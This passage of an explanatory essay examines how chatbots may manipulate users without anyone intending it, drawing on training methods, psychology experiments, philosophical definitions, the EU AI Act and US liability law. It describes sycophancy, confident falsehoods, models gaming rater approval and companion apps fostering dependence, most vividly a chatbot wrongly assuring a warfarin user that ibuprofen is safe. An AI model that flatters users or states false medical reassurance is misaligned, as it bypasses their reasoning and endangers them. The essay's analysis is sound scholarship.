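# How conversational AI can manipulate its users without intending to

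## How chatbots are trained and how people judge a speaker

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and people use them for everything from homework to medical worries. Sometimes a reply leaves its reader believing something false or acting against their own interests, even though the company behind the chatbot didn't want this and neither the company nor the program aimed to deceive. When this happens because the reply bypassed or distorted the reader's reasoning, one name for it is non-intentional manipulation. Philosophers dispute whether "manipulation" is the right word when nobody intends it.

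In an invented example, a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, has hurt his back. Late at night he tells a chatbot that he is in pain and frightened of making things worse, and adds that a few days of ibuprofen should be fine. The chatbot replies that it is so sorry he is hurting and that he is obviously looking after himself well. It says he is right and that a short course of ibuprofen is perfectly safe with warfarin. This is false, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a pharmacist would normally recommend another painkiller.

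The reply is wrong but sounds certain. It agrees with what the man had already half decided, and it is kind to him. False confidence, agreement and warmth recur throughout the research, sometimes together and sometimes separately. Kindness is not a fault in itself, since the same sympathy followed by a correct warning would have helped him.

### How a chatbot is made

Developers first train a model to predict text. They feed it an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.69 if the model gave the actual continuation a chance of one half and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred.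 Training therefore rewards the model for matching the text. On a web page that wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the model gets the lowest penalty by predicting "Sydney".

A model at this stage can continue any document, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may write five more, as if continuing a quiz. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example conversations in which people or other models have written good replies. The training works the same way as before, but the model now learns to imitate these replies. If they are confident and friendly, it learns that tone along with the facts.

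Preference training comes next. Raters see two replies to the same message and choose the one they like better. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each reply a score *r*, so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B comes out as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A leads by one point, the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is the best-known form of preference training. Some variants skip the separate reward model, and others use an AI model instead of people to compare replies.

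Nothing in that formula represents whether A is true. Truth influences training only indirectly, because much of the original text is accurate, the writers of example replies try to get things right, and raters mark down the errors they notice. A rater who knows nothing about warfarin can't mark down the ibuprofen answer but can tell which of two replies is more reassuring. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that a program has checked. For most conversation about health, work or family, no such check exists, so the reward depends on somebody's opinion of the reply. Experiments on training suggest that this pushes models towards flattery.

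### Sycophancy, hallucination, calibration and overreliance

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of language models "to excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". The chatbot is sycophantic if it calls ibuprofen safe because the man hoped it was. One way to test this is to ask again with the opposite slant ("ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, isn't it?") and see whether the answer flips. Telling him that he is obviously looking after himself well is social sycophancy, which is undue approval of a person's actions or self-image rather than of a factual claim.

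A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a medical guideline that doesn't exist. The main difference from sycophancy is that a hallucination can occur without any prompting from the user. One reply can easily contain both, for example when the invented guideline supports what the user wanted to hear.

Calibration is the match between how confident a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. The chatbot that said "perfectly safe" would be well calibrated only if the answers it gave that confidently were nearly always correct.

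Unlike the other terms, overreliance describes the person. It means acting on a system's wrong answer when the person would have done better to reject it, as the man does when he takes the tablets. A model can hallucinate often without any overreliance if its users check everything, so the number of false statements doesn't measure harm.

### Why people believe a confident speaker

Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic, is usually sensible. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. One has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better. The other knows nothing about the restaurants, so he does well to go along with her if she sounds surer than he does. Thomas and McFadyen had earlier shown mathematically that this rule lets people pool what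 they know efficiently, provided they want the same outcome and people generally sound as confident as their evidence warrants.

Pulford and colleagues tested the idea on 56 students in pairs. Each pair had to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. One partner had a good computer-made likeness of the suspect and the other had a poor one, and they could talk but not show each other the pictures. They earned the most if both chose the right face and nothing if they disagreed. The partner with the good likeness prevailed on 61% of trials, and the partner with the poor one on 32%. In a pilot study, people working alone from the poor likenesses had found the right face only 7% of the time. After talking with a better-informed partner, students with the same poor likenesses found it 60% of the time.

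The gap was much wider, 86% against 8%, when simple geometric shapes replaced the faces. In a further experiment, some pairs conferred face to face and others by instant messaging. The effect was about as strong in the typed conversations, though the researchers had expected these to go worse because they lacked tone and expression. Typed words, which most chatbots use, are therefore enough to produce the effect.

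These pairs could also describe what they saw, so some of the persuasion may have come from reasons and not from confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, separated the two by inventing the advisers. Their participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an adviser's estimate with a stated level of confidence, and could then revise their guess. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, unconfident ones 30%. Quite independently of that, an adviser was either right on all five photographs or wrong on all five. The measure of influence was the share of the distance to the advice that a participant moved:

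|final guess − first guess| / |advice − first guess|.

In their second study, with 377 people, the influence of an adviser's accuracy and confidence depended on whether participants got feedback. When they learned after each photograph how close the adviser had come, they moved 0.82 of the way towards accurate advisers and 0.53 towards inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no reliable difference. Without that feedback, they moved 0.93 of the way towards confident advisers and 0.60 towards unconfident ones, and accuracy made no difference.

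A third group could buy feedback on the adviser for one lottery ticket per photograph. People with an unconfident adviser bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five, compared with 0.63 times for people with a confident adviser. The adviser's confidence therefore persuaded people and also reduced the checking that might have shown that confidence to be unwarranted.

The man with the bad back is mostly in the position of the people without feedback. He could ring a pharmacist, though it would take time and be embarrassing, but he sees no reason to after being told "perfectly safe". The comparison is limited because the participants were mainly students playing for lottery tickets, and they had a decent reason to defer to the adviser, who the researchers said had seen a full-body picture. Confident speakers also lose credibility when their errors are visible. In the same researchers' first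 study, which gave 184 people free feedback, the adviser who was both confident and wrong was rated the least credible.

Overconfidence may benefit a speaker even when listeners get some feedback on whether the speaker was right. In all three experiments in Price and Stone (2004), *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, and tended to prefer the overconfident one.

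The cue is unsafe with a chatbot because the chatbot's tone is only weakly linked to the evidence. A person who is guessing tends to hesitate, and people who bluff tend to face consequences later. A language model can state a guess as smoothly as a well-established fact, and none of the basic training steps requires it to do otherwise.

### Agreement and kindness as evidence

Agreement is informative too, if the other person would have disagreed had you been wrong. "Yes, you're right" is therefore informative from a friend who often argues with you, but not from someone who says yes to everyone. The words sound the same in both cases, and a user who sees only his own conversation has little to compare them with.

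People take warmth (wording that signals care, empathy and closeness, whatever the content) as a sign of good intentions, much as they take confidence as a sign of competence. Listening to somebody's troubles takes time and attention, and people who do it are more often than not on that person's side. Most adults know that the cue fails with swindlers and some salesmen. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer whose confident promises about a car aren't very persuasive, because the buyer can see that their interests differ.

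I suspect that the two cues, sympathy and confidence, depend on each other, at least in print. Sympathy is one sign people use to decide that a speaker shares their interests, and shared interests make it reasonable to trust the speaker's confidence.

Pulford and colleagues did not test this. If it is true, a warm tone could weaken the wariness that normally limits how far a speaker's confidence persuades people. A language model can produce a sympathetic sentence as easily as any other.

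### Talking machines as company

The oldest evidence that people keep these habits with a machine, even though they know nobody is there, comes from a very simple program. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes software that scanned a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it by rule. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program matched the words "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and put a stock phrase in front to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It had no representation of hatred or of anything else in the sentence.

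Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had the program imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that the patient's own assumption creates the sense of being understood.

Weizenbaum (1967) told the story that made the program famous in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum also admitted that the program maintained the illusion of understanding by concealing its misunderstandings, and he thought this had to change. In 1976 he used stronger language, writing that short exposures to a simple program "could induce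 powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

This evidence is weak. The secretary may have wanted privacy simply because she didn't want her boss to read what she typed, not because she thought the program understood her. Weizenbaum's instructions told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never to leave the role. The Eliza Archaeology project has also found earlier versions of the best-known published conversation in the MIT archives, with signs that somebody tidied it up for print. The episode does show that a very simple program can give an impression of understanding, even if nobody planned to create a companion. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum never set out to build a chatbot and wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and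 misinterpret a conversation with a machine.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford ran controlled experiments under the name "computers are social actors". The best known, from 1994, drew on the fact that people are more polite about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. Thirty students took a short lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own teaching ("this computer performed extremely well"). Ten of them rated the computer on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other machine. The students seem to have been polite to the computer, although it had no voice or face and never called itself "I".

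People also responded to flattery from a computer. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance. Yet, much like the sincerely praised group, they felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one.

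Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, counted thirty-five studies supporting the idea that people respond socially to media such as computers. They argued that this response evolved to be automatic because, for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, likewise hold that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it. If so, knowing that a chatbot is not a person does little to stop people from responding to it as one.

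Later evidence has weakened this account. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and found ratings of 5.7 on both machines. If the response were as automatic as Reeves and Nass supposed, it should still have appeared thirty years later. Heyselaar proposes that people treat a machine socially only while the technology is new. The original result may also have been due to chance, since it came from only twenty students, and samples that small produce large differences by chance fairly often. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume that all computers share data, in which case they could have been polite in both rooms.

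It is hard to say how far this carries over to chatbots. The 1994 tutor avoided nearly every social cue, while a present-day chatbot says "I", apologises and offers comfort. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the old experiments mostly involved single sessions with fixed-rule computers, so they could not show what happens when a system remembers its user and adapts to them. According to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), a chatbot that mirrors its user's language creates a sense of closeness and trust with no mental states behind it, and people judge polite systems more trustworthy. By contrast, Heyselaar cites a study in which people chatted with a chatbot meant to be a friend for three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable each time. That chatbot was much cruder than current ones, so the decline may have come from familiarity or just from dull conversation.

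## Whether influence that nobody intended can be manipulation

Suppose a pharmacist had told the man on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe, and had flattered him a little to make the sale. Most people would say the pharmacist manipulated him. The chatbot could have used the same words and caused the same bleeding, but nobody wanted him to take the tablets. Whether this is also manipulation depends partly on how we define the word. The definition matters because calling something manipulation usually implies that somebody is to blame. Medical ethicists also widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, and European law bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems.

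Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), they usually contrast it with rational persuasion and coercion, but a lot of innocent influence is neither of these. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, influences the interviewer while giving them hardly any rational basis for judging what the candidate is like on other days. A definition has to exclude cases like this and still include guilt trips, and many philosophers have relied on the manipulator's intention to distinguish them.

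### Definitions that need an intention

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover if they tried. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open. A chatbot's agreement can be hidden in this sense, since a user may not know that the chatbot agrees with nearly everybody. But Susser and colleagues also wrote of "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions, in a passage that Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) quote in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Influence that nobody intends therefore doesn't meet the 2019 definition, however well hidden it is.

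Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In an example from Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), a woman called Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly how advertisers target people. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She hadn't planned to have children and she recognises the tactic, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Klenk thinks the advertisers are openly manipulating her.

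Klenk also points out an awkward consequence of the hidden-influence definition. If an influence stops being manipulation once people see through it, then governments can deal with manipulation by educating the public and leaving the products alone. A notice that a chatbot tends to flatter would be enough, provided users understood it. Yet the flattery might still work on those users, just as the computer's praise in Fogg and Nass's experiment worked even on people who knew it was empty.

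In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as the attempt to make somebody's beliefs, emotions or attention go wrong. A belief goes wrong by being false, an emotion by not suiting the situation, and attention by dwelling on something that matters little to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he plants suspicions that Othello has no good reason to hold. The man on warfarin ends up with a false belief about ibuprofen and a sense of relief that doesn't suit his situation, which closely matches the result Noggle describes, but nobody attempted to bring it about.

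The attempt may not be essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Noggle's early definition alongside a similar one by Anne Barnhill, who refers only to influencing people so that they fall short of such ideals, typically against their own interest. It also describes Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account", on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as acting against one's own better judgement. Someone makes this mistake when they keep chatting at two in the morning although they know they should be asleep. An influence can induce a mistake without anyone trying to, though this doesn't settle whether Noggle would call it manipulation.

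Other philosophers still require an intention, but a much weaker one. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how they get that person to do it, and that they need not be aware of this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. In Manne's telling, this seems to be the point of the presents, although Joan never consciously intends it. People also call small children manipulative even when the children are too young for elaborate schemes.

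Baron's version comes close to describing some AI companies. A company wants people to keep using its chatbot. If it knows that its training method tends to produce flattery and releases the chatbot without checking for it, "reckless" seems a fair description, and the influence isn't really unintended. That argument is weaker if the company couldn't have known. Industry definitions also don't always cover recklessness. Google DeepMind's keeps the word "deliberately".

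### Definitions that do without one

Klenk proposed in 2022 that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they aim to use a particular method to get another person to do, think or feel something, and don't care whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing so. By this definition, a parent who distracts a toddler into putting on shoes is manipulating the child, so manipulation is often harmless. The definition still requires someone who aims to influence another person.

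Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, revised the definition to depend on an influence's function instead of the manipulator's aim. He also dropped the word "careless" because it suggested sloppiness, and many manipulators plan carefully. Under the new definition, an influence is manipulative if its function is to have some effect on people and the goal of showing them reasons doesn't explain why it uses the means it does. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designers intended. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of holding attention, and its recommendations don't depend on whether a viewer has any reason to watch, for example, an extremist video.

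The definition may be too broad. Klenk borrows Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win votes, and thinks this politician is still manipulating them. A chatbot that correctly warns the man off ibuprofen and explains why would be in the same position if it gives the warning only because raters liked replies of that sort. Nearly everything it produces would then be manipulative, including its best answers. Klenk acknowledges this problem for generative AI but hasn't resolved it.

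One solution may be to look more closely at the training. When developers reward a model for correct answers in mathematics, or ask raters to check its reasoning, the quality of its reasons helps explain its output. Klenk himself suggests comparing the method used with the one somebody would choose to show people reasons. For the man on warfarin, the second method would include a sentence about bleeding.

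Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson considered three options in their chapter *Manipulative Machines* (2022). The conservative option is to adjust an existing definition based on the effects of an influence until it applies properly to machines. The dismissive option is to stop worrying about whether machines literally manipulate, so long as describing them that way helps people explain and predict what they do. The ameliorative option is to change the concept so that it picks out what people need protection from.

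*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), an article for general readers on a Cardiff University blog, illustrates the problem with an invented engineer at Instagram. The engineer builds an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that will interest people, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views far-right videos calling for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, and others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer foresaw none of this, so the manipulation can't be attributed to a manipulative person behind the algorithm.

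Dropping the intention requirement and defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making makes the definition too broad. Pepp and colleagues give the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and suddenly he wants to get drunk. Seeing the stranger changed what Daniel wanted without engaging his reasoning, but the stranger obviously didn't manipulate him.

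They reply that a behaviour is manipulative only if it is present partly because it tends to bypass people's reasoning. The algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to, whereas Daniel's reaction plays no part in explaining why the stranger looks the way he does. This condition separates the two cases without referring to what anybody wanted.

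A baby's face is a harder case for this definition. If evolution shaped it partly because it makes adults tender and protective before they think, it meets both conditions, yet few people would call a baby's face manipulative. Pepp and colleagues could accept that it is, or they could add that the influence must leave people worse off. Adding this condition would bring their definition closer to what people complain about in chatbots, but it would also exclude manipulation for someone's own good.

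Flattery from a chatbot also fits their definition less neatly than the Instagram case does. Instagram's algorithm maximises the very behaviour that viewers would reject on reflection, whereas preference training maximises a rater's approval. A rater may favour an agreeable reply simply because it is pleasant to read. Its later effect on somebody's use of medicine is then a side effect and doesn't explain why the chatbot flatters. But the confident, friendly wording may instead have convinced the rater that a false answer was true. The reply then earned its score by bypassing the rater's judgement, which meets the condition. Experiments are needed to show how often each of these happens.

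### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In 2023, Carroll and colleagues described four properties that definitions of manipulation draw on, rather than choosing between the definitions. They also asked how a researcher might measure each property in a machine.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a causal diagram with arrows from the system's actions to its reward. If one route runs

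reply → what the rater believes → rating,

then the system can gain by changing what the rater believes. The diagram shows only that such a gain is possible. A model may never find the strategy, because it had too little training or settled into some other habit. Time also matters. A recommendation system can't make someone addicted with one video, so it has more scope for manipulation when developers reward it for results over weeks.

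Intent is meant to distinguish systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that do something manipulative by chance. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that meeting this definition doesn't imply that a system is conscious, and doesn't excuse its designers. They also discuss three ways to make the definition testable.

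The first comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intended action *a* if it performed *a*, had at least one alternative, and

EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a*′) for every alternative *a*′,

where EU is expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely the system's own model of the world makes them. Ashton's criteria, which he modelled on criminal law, concern results. The system must have had alternatives, be able to detect the result, foresee that its action would cause it, and benefit from it. Both tests are hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can simply read off its model of the world or what it values.

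Kenton and colleagues' work on agents suggests an experiment that needs less access to the system, which is to change how its actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. If flattery stops working on a user and the chatbot keeps flattering, that looks like a habit left over from training. If it switches to guilt and then to alarm, depending on which keeps the user doing what earns it reward, planning becomes a much better explanation. Carroll and colleagues reported that there is no agreed test for this, or threshold for how much adaptation is enough.

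Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They say a person who knows about the influence is persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Their view conflicts with Klenk's, since Zaire knows about the advertisements and doesn't welcome them. Coercion also seems the wrong word for what happens to her, because she is free to ignore them.

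Carroll and colleagues report several proposals for defining harm. One, from Richens and colleagues, is that an action harms someone if, on balance, they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires deciding what "without it" means. The man with the bad back had half decided to take ibuprofen before he typed anything. If he would have taken it anyway, the chatbot did him no harm compared with saying nothing, but a great deal compared with answering correctly. The second comparison seems more sensible for a product that people consult for advice, but choosing it is a judgment about what a chatbot owes its users, which we can't settle by measurement.

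Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation, mainly because of difficulties with intent. Nobody can yet measure intent, which is a problem for any definition that includes it. But a definition without it may count a harmful reply as manipulation even if the system tried it only once, while exploring different behaviours in training.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a related argument, about truth rather than influence, in his essay *On Bullshit*, which first appeared in 1986. He distinguished liars, who have to keep track of the truth because they want to lead people away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true so long as it serves their purpose.

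Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They call speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker produces it without concern for truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the program's purpose is to produce text that looks like human writing. Whether it is also hard bullshit depends on whether one can credit the program with intentions. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the program normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process produces both its true and false sentences.

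The argument is useful against the idea that a false answer must be either an honest mistake or a lie, but it has weaknesses as an account of chatbots. A system's output can depend on the facts even if the system doesn't care about them, just as a thermometer's readings closely follow the temperature. This dependence is what matters to the user, and it varies with the training. Indifference to truth better describes a model that has only learned to imitate text than one whose developers also rewarded it for answers that a program had checked. Critics can also object that indifference is an attitude, so a program that can't care about truth can't be indifferent to it either.

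The label "soft bullshit" is also too broad to identify manipulation. If it applies to all of a chatbot's output, it applies to the correct warning about warfarin. It has little to do with warmth, either. "I'm so sorry you're hurting" may be insincere, but it doesn't affect the man by making him believe something false about the world. Klenk's concept of indifference is broader, because it concerns reasons of every kind, including reasons to feel reassured.

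### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases, all of them invented.

- **Random error.** A chatbot nearly always gives the right answer about warfarin. Programs like this choose their words partly by chance, and once in several thousand conversations the choice produces "safe" when it should have produced "unsafe". Nothing in the training favoured the mistake.
- **Trained flattery.** Raters preferred agreeable replies, so the chatbot learned to tell people they are right. The company didn't want this.
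- **Companion app.** A company tries out several replies to "goodnight" and keeps the one that holds users longest, in which the character says how lonely it will be.
- **Instructed liar.** A seller of supplements tells its chatbot to assure customers that a product is safe with warfarin, and knows that it isn't.

| Definition | Random error | Trained flattery | Companion app | Instructed liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
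| Hidden influence | No | No, since nobody intends it | Yes, if users can't easily see the tactic | Yes |
| Trickery, in Noggle's 1996 version | No | No, since nobody attempts it | Yes, if the company is trying to cause misplaced guilt | Yes |
| Indifference, in Klenk's 2024 version | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing reason, where this helps explain the behaviour | No | Yes, if replies won approval by getting round raters' judgement | Yes | Yes |
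| The four axes (a profile, not a verdict) | Covert and perhaps harmful, with no incentive or intent | Incentive, usually covert; intent unclear, harm varies | Incentive; clear intent in the company, unclear in the program | Strong on all four, at least for the seller |
| Bullshit (not a test of manipulation) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The seller lies; the program's words are still soft bullshit |

Leaving aside bullshit, which is a different charge, the definitions agree about the random error and the instructed liar. They also mostly agree about the companion app, because the company chose the tactic for its effect, even if it never wanted anyone to believe something false. They disagree mainly about trained flattery. Klenk's 2022 definition gives no clear answer in that case, because the answer depends on whether the company's wish to please its customers counts as an aim to influence them.

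A philosopher who thinks manipulation is a kind of wrongdoing has good reason to require intention, because a program can't be guilty of anything. The condition proposed by Pepp and colleagues is more useful for someone who wants to know which products to worry about. Unlike a random error, an influence that exists because it works on people will probably return whenever developers train for the same reward. Pepp and colleagues don't think that calling the algorithm the manipulator excuses its makers, and they believe companies should take precautions before releasing such systems.

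It may also be possible to do without the word "manipulation". Barnhill argues that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition is often less important than identifying which feature of an influence prompts the accusation and asking whether that feature is a problem. Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right. Neither argument helps a court apply a statute that uses the word "manipulative".

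### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" under certain conditions. As quoted in the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise wouldn't have. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

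"Purposefully" seems to require intention, but "or the effect" seems to remove that requirement. The Commission addressed this in guidelines published two days after the ban took effect, which don't bind the courts. It reads "purposefully manipulative" as covering techniques that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, and says the ban extends to systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so". It says a system may learn manipulation from examples in its training data, or may learn to game reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Commission cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues for the first possibility.

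The European Commission then makes an exception for systems whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental". It doesn't consider them to be using purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Similarly, a generative system that hallucinates, incidentally presenting false information, may fall outside the ban, especially if the provider has warned users, has built in safeguards, and neither intends nor deploys the system for sensitive areas such as health.

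The random error looks incidental, and the instructed lie clearly doesn't. Trained flattery is harder to classify because the company didn't want it but the training reward produced it, and the Commission doesn't say which of these facts decides the matter. The condition from Pepp and colleagues would give "incidental" a workable meaning by applying it to behaviour whose effect on people doesn't help to explain why the system shows it. It is also unclear how the passage on hallucination applies to a general-purpose chatbot that people ask about their medicines, even if its maker doesn't offer it for that.

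Two of the Commission's examples suggest that it expects the ban to cover unintended cases. In one, a wellbeing chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them into extreme exercise without rest or water. The system is prohibited if serious harm such as a heart attack is reasonably likely, even though the provider never intended it. In the other, a companion app uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which creates a risk of suicidal behaviour.

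Most flattery will still fall outside the bans because the harm must be significant. The Commission would have regulators consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether the effects accumulate, and how long they last or whether they can be undone. Bruises and temporary discomfort don't qualify. A serious bleed surely would, but a regulator would also need a plausible causal link, which is again hard to establish because the man had already half made his decision. The harm need not have happened yet. If it hasn't, regulators would consider whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen it and what the provider did to prevent it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission cites their size as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

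In July 2026 the EU amended Article 5 of the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026). According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulation still applies.

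The new bans are relevant mainly for how the legislators handled intention. A provider breaks them if it intends its system to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This is clearer than "objective, or the effect". A similar rule for manipulation would cover trained flattery that causes serious harm but not random errors, which nobody can reproduce on demand.

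### Liability in the United States

American courts already use foreseeability in this way when injured people sue. In a negligence case the plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a foreseeable injury. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A defendant is careless if

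*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that a fix would cost a chatbot company $1 million, and that without it there is a one-in-ten chance of harm worth $50 million. *P* × *L* is then $5 million, and the company should have paid for the fix. Judges and juries seldom have figures like these, but the formula shows that what the company wanted is beside the point.

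Product liability depends mainly on the product itself. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, wrote in 1998 that a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Courts in some states instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A maker can also be liable for failing to warn. If training led a model to flatter users, the alternative design might be the same model trained with less reward for agreement. The plaintiff would have to show that this alternative was feasible and would have made a difference.

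It is less certain that a chatbot's words count as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones were safe to eat. The court held that product liability doesn't extend to the ideas and expression in a book. A chatbot's false statement about ibuprofen seems similar to a book's false statement about mushrooms. But in May 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the companion app Character.AI where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. That was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. If other courts follow it, plaintiffs may find it easier to sue over a habit that a chatbot acquired in training, such as flattery, than over a single false sentence.

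Intent still matters in some areas of American law. Fraud generally requires it, which would matter for the seller of supplements. Carroll and colleagues report that manipulating a financial market is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while Britain doesn't require intent. Citing the legal scholar Lauren Willis, they add that most state and federal statutes on deceptive trade practices don't require proof of intent. Courts still treat intent as important evidence in these cases, but they have little precedent for finding it in an algorithm.

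## Mathematical models of a user and an agreeing chatbot

Several groups of researchers have modeled the conversation between a user and a flattering chatbot with a few equations. They can use such models to test whether flattery alone could lead someone who reasons perfectly well to firmly believe something false, even if nobody intends it, but not to estimate how many people chatbots mislead.

In February 2026, Chandra and colleagues published a model of this kind to explain delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a user grows steadily more certain of a false belief that the chatbot keeps affirming. The user in their model is an ideal reasoner who has no preference about what to believe.

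### A user, a bot and two pieces of news

The model is about a single yes-or-no fact, *H*. In the researchers' example, vaccines are either safe (*H* = 1, which is true) or dangerous (*H* = 0). The user initially assigns each a 50% probability. Every round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view 70% of the time and the opposite view 30% of the time.
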